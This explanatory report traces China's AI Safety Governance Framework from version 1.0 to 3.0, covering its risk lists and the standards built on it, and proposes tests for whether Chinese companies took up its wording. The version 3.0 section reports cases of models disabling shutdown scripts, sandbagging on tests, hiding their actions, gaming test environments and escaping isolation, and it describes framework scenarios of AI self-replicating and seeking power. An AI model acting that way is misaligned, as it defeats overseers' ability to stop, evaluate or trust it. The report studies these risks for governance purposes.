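# How Chinese AI companies took up the risk terms of the AI Safety Governance Framework

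## What the framework is and how its risk list changed from 2024 to 2026

The AI Safety Governance Framework (人工智能安全治理框架) is a Chinese guidance document that lists the risks of artificial intelligence and pairs them with countermeasures. A standards committee, TC260, published version 1.0 in September 2024, version 2.0 a year later and version 3.0 in September 2026. The risks include biased training data, interrupted chip supplies, the use of AI to build weapons, AI-assisted cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control.

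Chinese AI companies have used many of the framework's terms in joint commitments, white papers, speeches and announcements of new models. It is hard to tell how much of this language came from the framework, because researchers and governments elsewhere were using similar words before 2024. Any comparison has to start from the exact wording of each version, which changed a good deal in two years, most of all on loss of control.

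### Who issues it and what force it has

TC260, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, draws up many of China's technical standards for AI. It works on the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Sheehan and Singer (2025) rank the CAC as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI.

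A third body, CNCERT/CC, organised the institutes and companies that wrote version 2.0, according to the CAC's announcement, which appears in English in Geopolitechs' newsletter post *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. CNCERT/CC is the national computer emergency response centre and also sits under the CAC. Version 2.0 is a TC260 technical document. TC260 organised the drafting of version 3.0 itself. The official notice, reprinted in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre among the drafters, along with research institutes and companies that it does not name.

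No version of the framework is binding. Sheehan and Singer compare version 2.0 to the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST, which is guidance that may later feed into standards or regulation. They expect China to turn its guidance into standards or regulation much faster. Some passages in version 1.0 sound like law. One proposes registering AI systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity and applying safety requirements throughout their life cycle, but TC260 didn't specify the level, a registration office or a penalty. *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists the document as "enacted", which is true only in the sense that TC260 published it.

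The CAC's backing still gives companies a reason to read the framework, because the CAC issued China's rules on generative AI. MLex's *Update to China's AI framework* (2024) reported that Gao Lin, a CAC bureau director, called version 1.0 one of the government's "landmark achievements" on the day it came out.

The word 安全 (anquan) in the framework's title covers both safety and security, and TC260's own translators switched between the two. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), the official English text, uses "safety risks" in the heading of its chapter on risk classes and "safety and security risks" in an earlier subsection, while its opening principles give equal weight to development and "security". So a cut-off in the supply of foreign chips counts as one of AI's "inherent safety risks", along with hallucination and adversarial attack. A Chinese company that promises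 安全 may mean lawful content, data protection, defence against hackers or human control of AI, and translators have often picked one of these meanings for English readers.

### Version 1.0: two classes, with uncontrollable AI at the end

Version 1.0 lists 26 risks in two classes of 13. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, and application risks come from how people use it.

| Class | Group | Risks |
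|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Models and algorithms | Poor explainability; bias; weak robustness; theft and tampering; unreliable output; adversarial attack |
| Inherent | Data | Unlawful collection; harmful or poisoned training data; careless annotation; leaks |
| Inherent | AI systems | Flaws and backdoors; insecure computing infrastructure; supply chain disruption |
| Application | Cyberspace | Harmful content; fakes that mislead people or defeat identity checks; leaks by careless staff; cyberattack; flaws passed on when developers reuse a model |
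| Application | Real world | Economic and social harm from faulty systems; ordinary crime; weapons and other dual-use technology |
| Application | Cognition | Information cocoons; cognitive warfare |
| Application | Ethics | Discrimination and a wider "intelligence divide"; disruption of the social order; AI becoming uncontrollable |

Some later accounts attribute a third class of risks to version 1.0. Geopolitechs, for example, lists job losses, the electricity use of data centres and students losing their creativity by relying on AI under that class. Most of these come from version 2.0. The 2024 text mentions changing views of employment but has no entry on electricity. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a comparison from the European standardisation expert posted to China, also dates the third class to 2025.

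The last of the 26 risks is AI escaping human control, under the heading "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". It is in the ethics group, after discrimination and shifting attitudes to work, fertility and education. TC260 describes it in one sentence, as AI that might gather outside resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans.

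The 2024 risk list does include the phrase "loss of control", but in a more mundane sense. In the entry on faulty systems in finance, energy, traffic and medicine, TC260 lists degraded performance, interruption and loss of control as possible results of improper use or an outside attack. A self-driving car that stops responding to its controls would be an example. The Chinese word, 失控, is itself ambiguous. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) explains that it can mean that a thing stops working according to its rules or people's wishes, or that people lose the ability to steer and manage it. The glossary reports finding no AI-specific definition of the word in Chinese-language literature.

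Version 1.0 covers misuse more fully than escape. Under cyberspace risks, TC260 warns that AI can automate cyberattacks or make them more efficient, for instance by finding vulnerabilities, cracking passwords, writing malicious code and sending phishing emails, which lowers the skill an attacker needs. Under real-world risks, in the entry on dual-use technology, it warns that AI could greatly reduce the ability non-experts need to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The same entry covers cyber weapons that search for flaws across a wide range of targets, so cyberattacks appear under both cyberspace and real-world risks.

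The framework's countermeasures are weaker than its descriptions of the risks. Two of the measures for weapons could have some effect: developers should keep sensitive data from the nuclear, biological, chemical and missile fields out of training sets, and they should get better at tracing what their systems end up doing. A more general measure is to remove features that people might abuse. For cyberattack, the table of risks and remedies at the back of the document lists only one technical remedy, a mechanism to stop outsiders from interfering with a running model. That would not stop an attacker who uses an intact model as its maker built it. The remedy for uncontrollable AI is "high-efficient emergency management and control measures" for systems in government departments, critical infrastructure and similar places.

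The safety organisation Concordia AI quickly pointed out the gap in its newsletter, AI Safety in China. It welcomed the inclusion of frontier risks (the severe risks of the most capable models, chiefly weapons misuse, cyberattack and loss of control) but said the technical measures largely failed to address them. That criticism is fair on cyberattack and loss of control, and a little harsh on weapons. The guidelines for developers in the final chapter support it. Their ten points cover ethics reviews, data, testing and version control, but none mentions weapons or escape from human control. The clearest instruction to keep AI under human control is addressed to users in key sectors, who have the least influence over how the model behaves.

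### Version 2.0: loss of control becomes a principle

The CAC released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 as a bilingual document, with the English text after the Chinese. In *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, a report for the state newspaper China Daily, Jiang (2025) noted that the drafters attributed the revision to breakthroughs "beyond expectation". Reasoning models had sharply increased AI's capabilities, and efficient, lightweight open models had made it far easier to deploy.

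Version 1.0 opened with four principles: prudence, agility, a mix of technical and managerial measures, and international openness. TC260 now added a fifth, on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. Hong Yanqing, a Beijing Institute of Technology professor who wrote a commentary on the text, thought its purpose was to protect against runaway risks that could threaten human survival. Loss of control here means that people lose command of AI, a far more serious failure than the stalled car of 2024.

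A new appendix on the "Fundamental Principles for Trustworthy AI" makes the idea somewhat more concrete. The first principle is human control. Sheehan and Singer quote the requirement that humans keep the final decision at critical stages of an AI system, and they point to circuit breakers and one-click control, the safeguards proposed for "extreme situations". Both safeguards are meant to halt a system immediately, but neither tests whether the system would resist being halted, a problem that TC260 took up only in 2026.

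The risk list now has a third class, derivative risks, which covers AI's effects on society at large. The examples Jiang quotes include weaker demand for traditional labour, data centres that use up electricity, land and water, emotional dependence on human-like chatbots, and pressure on established ideas of work, childbirth and education. Uncontrollable AI is now in this class too. Its description repeats the 2024 sentence almost item by item, from outside resources and self-replication to self-awareness and the search for power. TC260 added a cause, a sudden leap in intelligence that it says nobody can rule out, and a blunter ending, in which AI vies "with humanity for control".

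The weapons entry changed too. Its new heading concerns loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. "Loss of control" here refers to the spread of that knowledge, which can mislead anyone who searches company documents for the phrase. TC260 explains that developers train models on broad datasets that may include the basics of such weapons, and that some systems add retrieval tools that look up further material. Extremists or terrorists could then obtain the know-how and use it. Sheehan and Singer consider this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that modern AI training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge. The remedy they quote, keeping sensitive data out of training, was already in version 1.0.

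Version 2.0 also has a scheme for grading risks, where 1.0 had only the idea of grading AI systems. Three factors decide the grade:

- the application scenario, meaning what the system is for
- the level of intelligence of the system
- the scale on which people use it

The scheme has five grades, which SESEC translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Two of its three grading factors concern deployment, so it measures something different from the thresholds in a frontier safety framework, a policy in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches them. A model that could help design a pathogen but that hardly anyone uses would score high on intelligence and low on scale, and the factors alone do not settle which score should count for more. Sheehan and Singer found the scheme high-level and a bit bureaucratic.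 Its drafters expected each sector's regulators to adapt it, and TC260 began work on a formal grading standard within ten days.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, became a separate concern in 2025. Chinese developers had released many of them, with general support from the government, and Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the dangers. One danger is that a defect in a base model spreads to everything built on it, which version 1.0 had already touched on in its entry on model reuse. The other is that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". TC260 called for more careful assessment of how flaws spread from foundation and open-source models, which does not address criminal misuse. Sheehan and Singer reasonably call the measures unsatisfying.

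Commentators differ on how much these changes altered Chinese priorities. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, who was writing on the CAC's own website and had reason to be generous, called the move from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control a "major leap". Sheehan and Singer, who had no such reason, also saw real movement on open models, weapons and human control, but they expected control of political content to remain the core of China's binding AI rules.

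### Version 3.0: deceptive models, agents and attacks without an attacker

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, keeping the three classes, the grading scheme and the principle on loss of control. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says the framework was revised again because AI had gone from answering questions to carrying out tasks. It also says there are signs that AI development is speeding itself up as models recursively improve themselves, and that it is an open question whether the pace and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control.

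The most telling change is a new entry among the inherent risks, listed with ordinary model defects such as hallucination and weak safeguards. It covers behaviour that departs from expectations. To finish a task, a model may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around safety protections. It may also deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A box beside the entry describes cases from industry reports. Some models, told to shut down, altered or disabled the shutdown script and went on working. Others recognised a test and deliberately did worse on it, or covered up what they had done. Some also exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, broke out of isolation and intruded into real systems outside.

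TC260 thus now treats part of what it listed in 2024 under ethics and the future as a present technical fault, with incidents cited. The framework adds that such behaviour casts doubt on the value of safety evaluation and on the ability to interrupt a system. The introduction to the risk chapter still lists AI breaking free of human control as an extreme possibility among derivative risks.

TC260 also still uses 失控 in its older, mechanical sense. In a passage on groups of robots in warehouses, factories and traffic, the word describes a single machine that goes out of control and sets off a chain of accidents. Anyone who counts the word in a company's documents has to check which sense each use has.

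Agents, meaning AI systems that plan and act on their own through software tools, get a group of four risks at the head of the application class:

- stolen credentials or excessive permissions
- plans that drift from the user's intention, or that an attacker hijacks
- compromised tools and plug-ins
- corrupted or stolen memory

Agents also have their own appendix on risk management, the longest of the three. The principle on loss of control now lists agents whose behaviour gets out of control as a prominent risk, and adds a system of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In 2025 the principle covered AI in general.

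The cyberattack risks have changed more than any others on the list. Version 1.0 covered people who use AI to attack. Version 3.0 keeps that risk and describes it in stronger terms, with attackers now able to direct complex operations in everyday language or build and spread autonomous cyber weapons. It adds that defences relying on fixed rules and known samples may fail structurally. It also adds a risk with no human attacker, in which an agent pursuing a legitimate goal oversteps its rules, forms the intention to attack and carries out the attack. In a severe case, this could cause large network incidents without warning. The new entry combines misuse and loss of control, which were separate items in 2024, because the harm is a cyberattack and the cause is an AI system that escaped its limits.

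The framework's treatment of open-weight models is sharper and more even-handed than before. Users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and its maker cannot push a repair to every copy. According to the framework, closed models also have faults: the maker alone designs the safeguards, the rules are opaque, and outsiders can hardly audit them.

In the opening statement of principles, TC260 commits to actively studying consensus rules for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, without proposing any rules or setting a date. The corresponding passage of 1.0 contains no similar commitment. In 2024 the threats that called for timely measures were those to national security, the public interest and individual rights. By 2026 threats to the survival and development of humanity had been added.

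### Foreign governments or domestic companies

A clause about international consensus suggests an international audience, as do several other details. Version 1.0 opens with the aim of implementing the Global AI Governance Initiative, the Chinese government's proposal for governing AI worldwide, and of building consensus among governments, international organisations and companies. All three versions have an official English text. The state paper Science and Technology Daily presented 2.0 to its English readers under a title that emphasises global collaboration, *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025). Versions 1.0 and 3.0 both include a complaint that unnamed countries use export controls to disrupt the AI supply chain, which seems aimed at Washington. The front page of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* shows a brief on 3.0, dated 23 September 2026, titled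 "What China's new AI safety framework tells us before Xi meets Trump".

Sheehan and Singer judged that version 2.0 was aimed more at a domestic audience than an international one. Their best evidence is that within four months of version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a plan of the technical standards needed to put it into effect, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by the time they wrote. They also note that the CAC released 2.0 during its own cybersecurity week, an event for a domestic audience, although the United Nations General Assembly was only a week away. At the Assembly, China instead launched an initiative on international cooperation in applying AI. Geopolitechs describes a similar split, in which the CAC uses the yearly updates to keep its influence at home while a new World AI Cooperation Organization represents China abroad.

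The timing also weakens the case for reading 3.0 as a signal to the American president. TC260 has released a version during China's annual cybersecurity week three years in a row, and China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports that 3.0 came out at the opening of the 2026 event in Jinan. The release would probably have come in mid-September with or without a summit. The new clause on catastrophic risks is better evidence of a diplomatic purpose, because it doesn't obviously help a company decide how to test a model.

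The two readings fit different parts of the document. The preface and principles are addressed partly to other governments, while the risk list, the countermeasures and the guidelines are for people who build and run AI systems in China. AGORA's editors, who had to choose, classed version 1.0 as applying mainly to the private sector. In the text, TC260 asked the industry associations for cybersecurity and AI to draw up self-regulation conventions that go beyond what regulation requires, a request that could hardly be meant for foreigners.

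## How to tell that a company took its words from the framework

A Chinese developer that warns of "loss of control" in 2026 could have taken the term from TC260's framework, a foreign safety policy or a speech by the president. Dates rule out some of these sources, since nobody could borrow from the framework before TC260 published version 1.0 on 9 September 2024. The exact Chinese wording is more useful, because TC260 uses a few phrases that hardly anyone else does.

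### Rival sources

A company could have learned to talk about severe AI risks from at least five other places:

- October 2023: the Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative
- November 2023: the Bletchley Declaration, which China signed with the United States and others at a summit in Britain
- May 2024: the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers, a Chinese company among them, made at a summit in Seoul
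- July 2025: the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, since followed by a version 2.0
- July 2026: Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai

Chinese officials were using similar language even earlier. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, warned the Security Council that AI could become "a runaway wild horse" and said that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the American research institute MIRI, includes his remarks as evidence that Beijing wants to coordinate on AI. MIRI had reason to pick the most encouraging lines, but that doesn't change when Zhang spoke or what he said.

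The Initiative is the hardest source to separate from the framework, because TC260 wrote version 1.0 to implement it. *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on managing AI risk in industry from CAICT, the think tank of China's industry ministry, opens its preface with the Initiative and its call for AI that is safe, reliable, controllable and fair. The report came out in December 2024, three months after version 1.0. If a company promised "controllable" AI that winter, the word alone can't show which of the two texts it was following.

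At Bletchley, governments warned of deliberate misuse and of problems in controlling AI, and asked for systems that are "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". At Seoul, companies promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. So the idea of misuse and loss of control as a pair of severe risks was already circulating before TC260 published the framework.

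The Shanghai framework is easier to recognise. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes its "yellow lines", which give early warning, and its "red lines", which mark unacceptable risk. A model that approaches a yellow line needs stronger protection and more oversight, and one that crosses a red line may not be developed further or released. The framework sets detailed thresholds for cyber offence, biological threats and loss of control. For example, a model crosses one biological red line if it lowers the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful agents, and the framework prescribes named tests for this. TC260's framework has no such lines, so a company that reports where its model stands against them is following the Shanghai framework.

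A Chinese company that sells abroad could be using the phrase "loss of control" because of foreign rules rather than the framework. Zhang and colleagues list four severe risks in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: weapons, loss of control, cyberattack and manipulation. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers models that might evade their developer's control.

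### Xi's speech of July 2026

The latest and most authoritative alternative source for a company's wording is Xi's speech at the opening of the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026. The official English version, Xi's *Full text* (2026), includes a call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. She doubts that it proves concern about misaligned models in the sense foreign safety researchers use. She points out that "controllable" can refer in Chinese policy to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

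Xi also spoke of "inherent and secondary risks". TC260's classification has "inherent" and "derivative" risks in English, but the Chinese terms are the same, 内生 and 衍生. In the official English of version 3.0, TC260 itself translated 衍生 as "secondary" in one chapter and "derivative" in another. Xi left out the middle category, application risks, although he asked in the next sentence for measures against abuse and malicious use. TC260 had all three categories ten months before he spoke, so his speechwriters may have taken the pair from version 2.0, but they may equally have drawn on phrases that officials share.

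Two months later, TC260 plainly borrowed from Xi. The first sentence of its preface to version 3.0, on the "unprecedentedly active period" of AI innovation, repeats word for word a passage in a Chinese text of his speech, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The preface then promises to answer the four questions Xi had posed. TC260 also added a system of laws, monitoring and emergency response to its principle on loss of control, following a list in the speech. That list predates the July speech. Zhang and colleagues quote Xi asking for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response at a Politburo study session in April 2025.

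A company that used any of this language after July 2026 was probably following the president, whatever else it had read. Samm Sacks of New America, who attended the conference, describes speeches full of careful policy guidance that companies "will interpret and may benefit from aligning with". The words companies repeated could also depend on which official summary they read. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, keeps "inherent and secondary risks" but drops the sentence on loss of control.

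### What 失控 can mean

A reader has to know whether a company used "out of control" to mean a malfunction or an escape from human control before asking where it found the term. In a December 2025 entry for the Tsinghua CISS glossary, Li Qiang, a scholar of military law, defines the term for AI in a way that includes both senses. Under this definition, an AI system is out of control if it fails to operate in line with the objectives people intended, or if people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene.

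The "or" makes this definition very broad. A booking system that keeps reserving the wrong hotel fails the first half, even though anyone can switch it off. A model that disables its own shutdown script fails the second half, and only this failure resembles the escape from human control that TC260 warns about. Li also includes two narrower uses under the definition, one for AI agents that depart from their planned behaviour and one for the spread of weapons knowledge, for which version 2.0 uses the same word.

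Li suggests making the idea more precise by borrowing two tests that international law uses to decide whether a state controls an armed group. "Overall control" means organising, coordinating or planning the group's actions as well as supporting it. "Effective control" requires direct orders for the particular act. An AI agent that works for hours on one general instruction might be under overall control but not effective control, since nobody ordered its individual steps. No Chinese company has to use either test, but they show how much a promise to "prevent loss of control" leaves open when it doesn't define control.

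A company's use of 失控 should count as evidence of the framework's influence only where the term means that people have lost the power to direct or stop an AI system.

### Four degrees of uptake

Companies can take up the framework more or less thoroughly, and four degrees cover the range:

- General overlap: the company uses words such as "misuse" or "loss of control" that are also in the framework but were common elsewhere.
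- Distinctive wording: the company uses a phrase that is characteristic of the framework, without naming it.
- Citation: the company names the framework.
- Application: the company uses the framework's categories in a test, an internal procedure or a decision about releasing a model.

The order reflects how much each kind of evidence shows about the framework's influence. A company can reach a later degree without passing through the earlier ones. For example, an engineer could build a test on TC260's categories and never mention them in public.

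A company can cite the framework without changing much about how it tests its models. In a television interview that 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) reprinted, the law professor Wen Yuheng said that regulators can use version 3.0 as a ruler to measure companies, and that companies that follow it will earn more trust from customers. Both are reasons to mention the framework in a press release.

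Applying the framework's risk terms is harder to fake than repeating them, but it is easy to credit the framework for tests that other rules prompted. China's rules on generative AI already require security assessments of many public services, and a national standard of April 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, lists 31 risks to check. According to Zhang and colleagues, these concern content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. A company that reports testing for all 31 has followed the standard, but it may not have tested for escape from human control.

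### The distinctive phrases

Four of TC260's formulations are unusual enough to count as distinctive wording.

| Formulation | First version | Nearest wording elsewhere | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent, application and derivative risks (内生、应用、衍生) | 2.0 | Xi's "inherent and secondary risks" | Strong if all three classes appear; weak for Xi's pair alone after July 2026 |
| Trustworthy application, preventing loss of control (可信应用、防范失控) | 2.0 | "Trustworthy AI" abroad; Xi's "forestall loss of control" | Strong as a pair; weak for either half |
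| Nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons (核生化导) | 1.0 | Foreign lists with "radiological" and no missiles | Good, with a reservation about export controls |
| Grading by scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use | 2.0 | Shanghai's yellow and red lines | Strong |

Half of the second phrase comes from abroad. Hong Yanqing, the professor who wrote a commentary on version 2.0, told China Daily that it responds to international concepts such as "trustworthy AI". A company's use of that term is therefore almost no evidence that it took its words from the framework.

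Foreign policies usually list chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. TC260 leaves out radiological weapons and adds missiles, probably because it was thinking of export controls. In version 1.0 the list appears under "dual-use items and technologies", and China's controls on dual-use exports also cover nuclear, biological, chemical and missile goods. A company with a large export business, such as Huawei, could know the list from its own lawyers, but few people writing about chatbots would think of missiles unprompted.

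English summaries tend to leave out this detail. Sheehan and Singer quote the missile wording but use "CBRN" when they describe the framework themselves, and Zhang and colleagues list the weapons it names as "biological, chemical, nuclear, and cyber". Anyone who compares a company's policy with these summaries could miss a borrowing that is obvious in Chinese.

Use of the three grading factors is the best evidence that a company took its words from the framework, because none of the other possible sources combines them. It may become less direct evidence once TC260 finishes its grading standard, because companies will probably see the factors there first.

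### One sentence, classed with and without missiles

Suppose a developer publishes this sentence, in Chinese, in 2026: "Without safeguards, our model could help people with no training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons." By that date the developer could have borrowed from the framework, and the worry about non-experts is in TC260's list of risks. But the same worry is common in foreign safety policies, and the word "radiological" suggests that the developer had one of those in mind, so the sentence counts as general overlap.

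If the sentence ended with "nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles" instead, its meaning would barely change, but the list would be TC260's, and the sentence would count as distinctive wording. It could lose that status if the company used the same list before September 2024, which would mean it didn't get the list from the framework, or if the sentence comes from a passage on export compliance, where trade law is the more likely source.

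If the developer adds "in line with the AI Safety Governance Framework", the sentence becomes a citation. It would count as application only if the company acted on the list, for example by testing whether the model helps with each of the four kinds of weapon and delaying release if it does.

Comparing the wording doesn't measure how careful a company is. If the developer who wrote "radiological" also ran the biology tests that the Shanghai framework recommends, published the scores and withheld a model, its wording would still show only general overlap with TC260's framework. But its model would probably be safer than that of a competitor who copied the word "missiles" and tested nothing.

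### Where the test fails

Some companies helped to write the framework, so when they use one of its distinctive phrases, they may be repeating their own contribution. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgements of version 2.0. Another TC260 document, *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft guide on the safe use of AI, lists Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Ant Group and Volcano Engine (ByteDance's cloud business) among its drafters.

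At least one term, "behavioural loss of control" (行为失控), may have started with companies. China Telecom, Huawei, Ant Group and others released a white paper on governing AI agents in September 2025, during the cybersecurity week in which version 2.0 came out, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *First White Paper on AI Agent Security Governance* (2025). The Tsinghua glossary apparently takes the term from the companies' white paper. A year later, TC260 used it for agents in version 3.0.

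The Shanghai framework isn't fully separate from official standards work either. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Sheehan says that Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Laboratory, now leads a new working group on technical standards for AI safety. The framework's yellow and red lines could therefore enter official standards. If they did, finding them in a company's policy would be weaker evidence that the company had followed Shanghai rather than TC260.

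Translation causes a different kind of error. A company's English release may translate the same Chinese risk category as "secondary", "derivative" or "societal", and a translator may write "CBRN" where the original mentions missiles. English wording can suggest that a company borrowed from the framework, but confirming this requires the Chinese text.

A company's documents from before September 2024 show which risk terms it already used. A company that promised at Seoul to guard against severe risks already had the general vocabulary, so its later mentions of misuse and loss of control are not evidence that the framework influenced it. A change in its wording after 2024 would be evidence, for example if it added missiles to its weapons list or sorted risks into TC260's three classes.

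## Companies as co-authors of the framework and of the standards built on it

TC260 thanked Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgements of version 2.0 of the framework. Sheehan and Singer give the two as examples alongside research laboratories, universities and state technical institutes, so TC260 may have thanked other companies too. Alibaba and Huawei both develop large AI models and sell cloud computing, so they have a stake in how regulators describe the risks.

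State media did not name the companies when version 2.0 was released. Jiang (2025), in *New AI safety governance framework unveiled*, referred to "industry enterprises" and Lin to "leading enterprises". Version 3.0 also has a page of acknowledgements, but TC260's preface mentions only "industry enterprises" (行业企业), and the companies named in 2.0 may not be named again in 3.0.

The case that companies co-wrote the framework is weakest for version 1.0. In the introduction, TC260 treats companies as part of its audience, but some may have helped with the drafting, since TC260 regularly involves companies in its standards work.

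### How a TC260 standard comes about

TC260 drafts standards through working groups, whose members come from state institutes, universities, companies and other organisations. Until 2026, one group covered both AI and other new technologies, such as quantum computing. On 20 March 2026 TC260 set up a separate AI safety group, WG9, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. None of WG9's five leaders works for a company. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory is the chair, and the four vice-chairs come from CNCERT/CC, the industry ministry's think tank CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and the state's centre for evaluating information security.

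Companies contribute to standards at the drafting stage. TC260 invites organisations to help write a planned standard, and those that join become its "drafting units" (起草单位), usually with a state institute in the lead. They produce a draft, TC260 opens it to public comment, and the drafters revise it. For a national standard, the committee must then review the draft and the state's standardisation authorities must approve it. Companies must follow a standard labelled "GB", while one labelled "GB/T" is a recommendation, though a regulator can still rely on it.

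A practice guide is quicker to produce than a standard and has less force. In the preface to its January 2026 draft guide on the safe use of AI, TC260 describes such guides as technical documents that its secretariat organises and issues to spread knowledge of standards and offer practical direction.

The 22 organisations listed as drafters of that guide give a good picture of who takes part. Fourteen are state or state-backed bodies, including the information centres of several ministries, and two are state banks, the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China and the Agricultural Bank of China. The other six are technology companies: Volcano Engine, Kuaishou, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi and Ant Group. The model developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI are not named, although the list ends with "and others". The guide is about using AI, which partly explains why banks and big platforms outnumber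 specialist model developers.

The list also names about fifty individuals without giving their employers. Two of them, Zhang Zhen and Wang Zhiwei, share their names with a WG9 vice-chair from CNCERT/CC and an official at the CAC's data and technology centre. These are very probably the same people, since both bodies are drafting units. Both bodies also worked on the framework. A fairly small circle of officials seems to work on both the framework and the guides, and companies that join the drafting get to know them.

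Companies can also initiate standards through industry bodies. In CCTV News's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance says that these bodies can bring users and security vendors together to write association standards, and even industry or national ones. In a national guide to standardising the AI industry, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, officials also call for closer collaboration on standards along the production chain.

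### From the framework into standards

TC260's plan for turning the framework into standards is the AI Safety Standards System V1.0, which it published in draft in January 2025. By the spring of 2026 it had not updated the plan to match version 2.0 of the framework, so the plan was still based on the 2024 text, which had thin measures on uncontrollable AI. AI Safety in China expected a revised plan to be among WG9's first tasks.

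The documents that TC260 has issued or begun differ a good deal in force and in the risks they cover.

| Document | Date | Force | Risks it takes up | Loss of control or weapons misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service security requirements (TC260-003, then GB/T 45654-2025) | 2024 and 2025 | Recommended, but tied to security assessments | Harmful content, discrimination, commercial and personal rights, reliability | Absent from the 31 risks |
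| Labelling standard | In force since September 2025 | Mandatory | Fakes that mislead people | None |
| Emergency response guide | September 2025 | Guidance | Harmful content, data incidents, attacks on AI systems | None, apart from brief mentions of cyberattack |
| Risk grading standard | Drafting call in September 2025 | Still in preparation in April 2026 | Grading by scenario, intelligence and scale | Possible, through the score for intelligence |
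| Agent standards | Proposed in 2026 | None yet | Data leaks, misuse of tools, failures that spread | Some limits on autonomy |

Labelling is the clearest case of a risk from the framework that became a legal duty. Providers must mark AI-generated content both visibly and in the file's metadata. Sheehan and Singer count the labelling standards among the domestic rules the framework produced. That gives the framework a little too much credit, since TC260 had already issued a practice guide on labelling in August 2023, a year before version 1.0. The framework made this existing work part of a larger scheme.

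The emergency response guide came out on 22 September 2025, a week after TC260 had made preventing loss of control one of the framework's five principles. AI Safety in China describes three types of incident in it:

- content security, meaning harmful or illegal output
- data security, such as leaks and poisoned data
- cyberattacks on AI systems, such as tampering with a model or overwhelming a service

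Under the guide, companies grade incidents on four levels, by the importance of the service or data affected, the business loss and the harm to society. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security is at the highest level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data is one level down. Companies are also expected to set up response teams, run drills, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, suspend a service where necessary and report significant incidents to regulators.

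The guide treats misuse for cyberattack as a content problem, and one of its examples of harmful output is an AI system that shares hacking or data theft techniques. It does not mention other dangerous misuse or loss of control. If a model refused a shutdown command and harmed nobody, the incident would fit none of the three types, and its severity would be close to zero because the scale measures damage already done. The newsletter points out that the monitoring and the reporting line could still be useful if TC260 added such incidents later. A company that has practised suspending a faulty chatbot is better prepared to stop an agent that misbehaves.

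The call for organisations to help write a risk grading standard followed three days later. This standard matters more for frontier risks than the other documents, because a grade could determine how strictly a company has to control its model. TC260's priorities for 2026, published on 4 April, include what is apparently the same project under the name "AI application security classification and grading". The word "application" suggests that companies will grade each use of AI, such as a medical chatbot or a trading assistant, rather than the model behind it. A developer that releases model weights without running a service might then have little to grade. The drafters could close that gap by weighting the level of intelligence heavily enough that it alone would put a very capable model in a high grade. Companies that joined the drafting have an interest in how the factors combine.

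### Agents and the limits of human control

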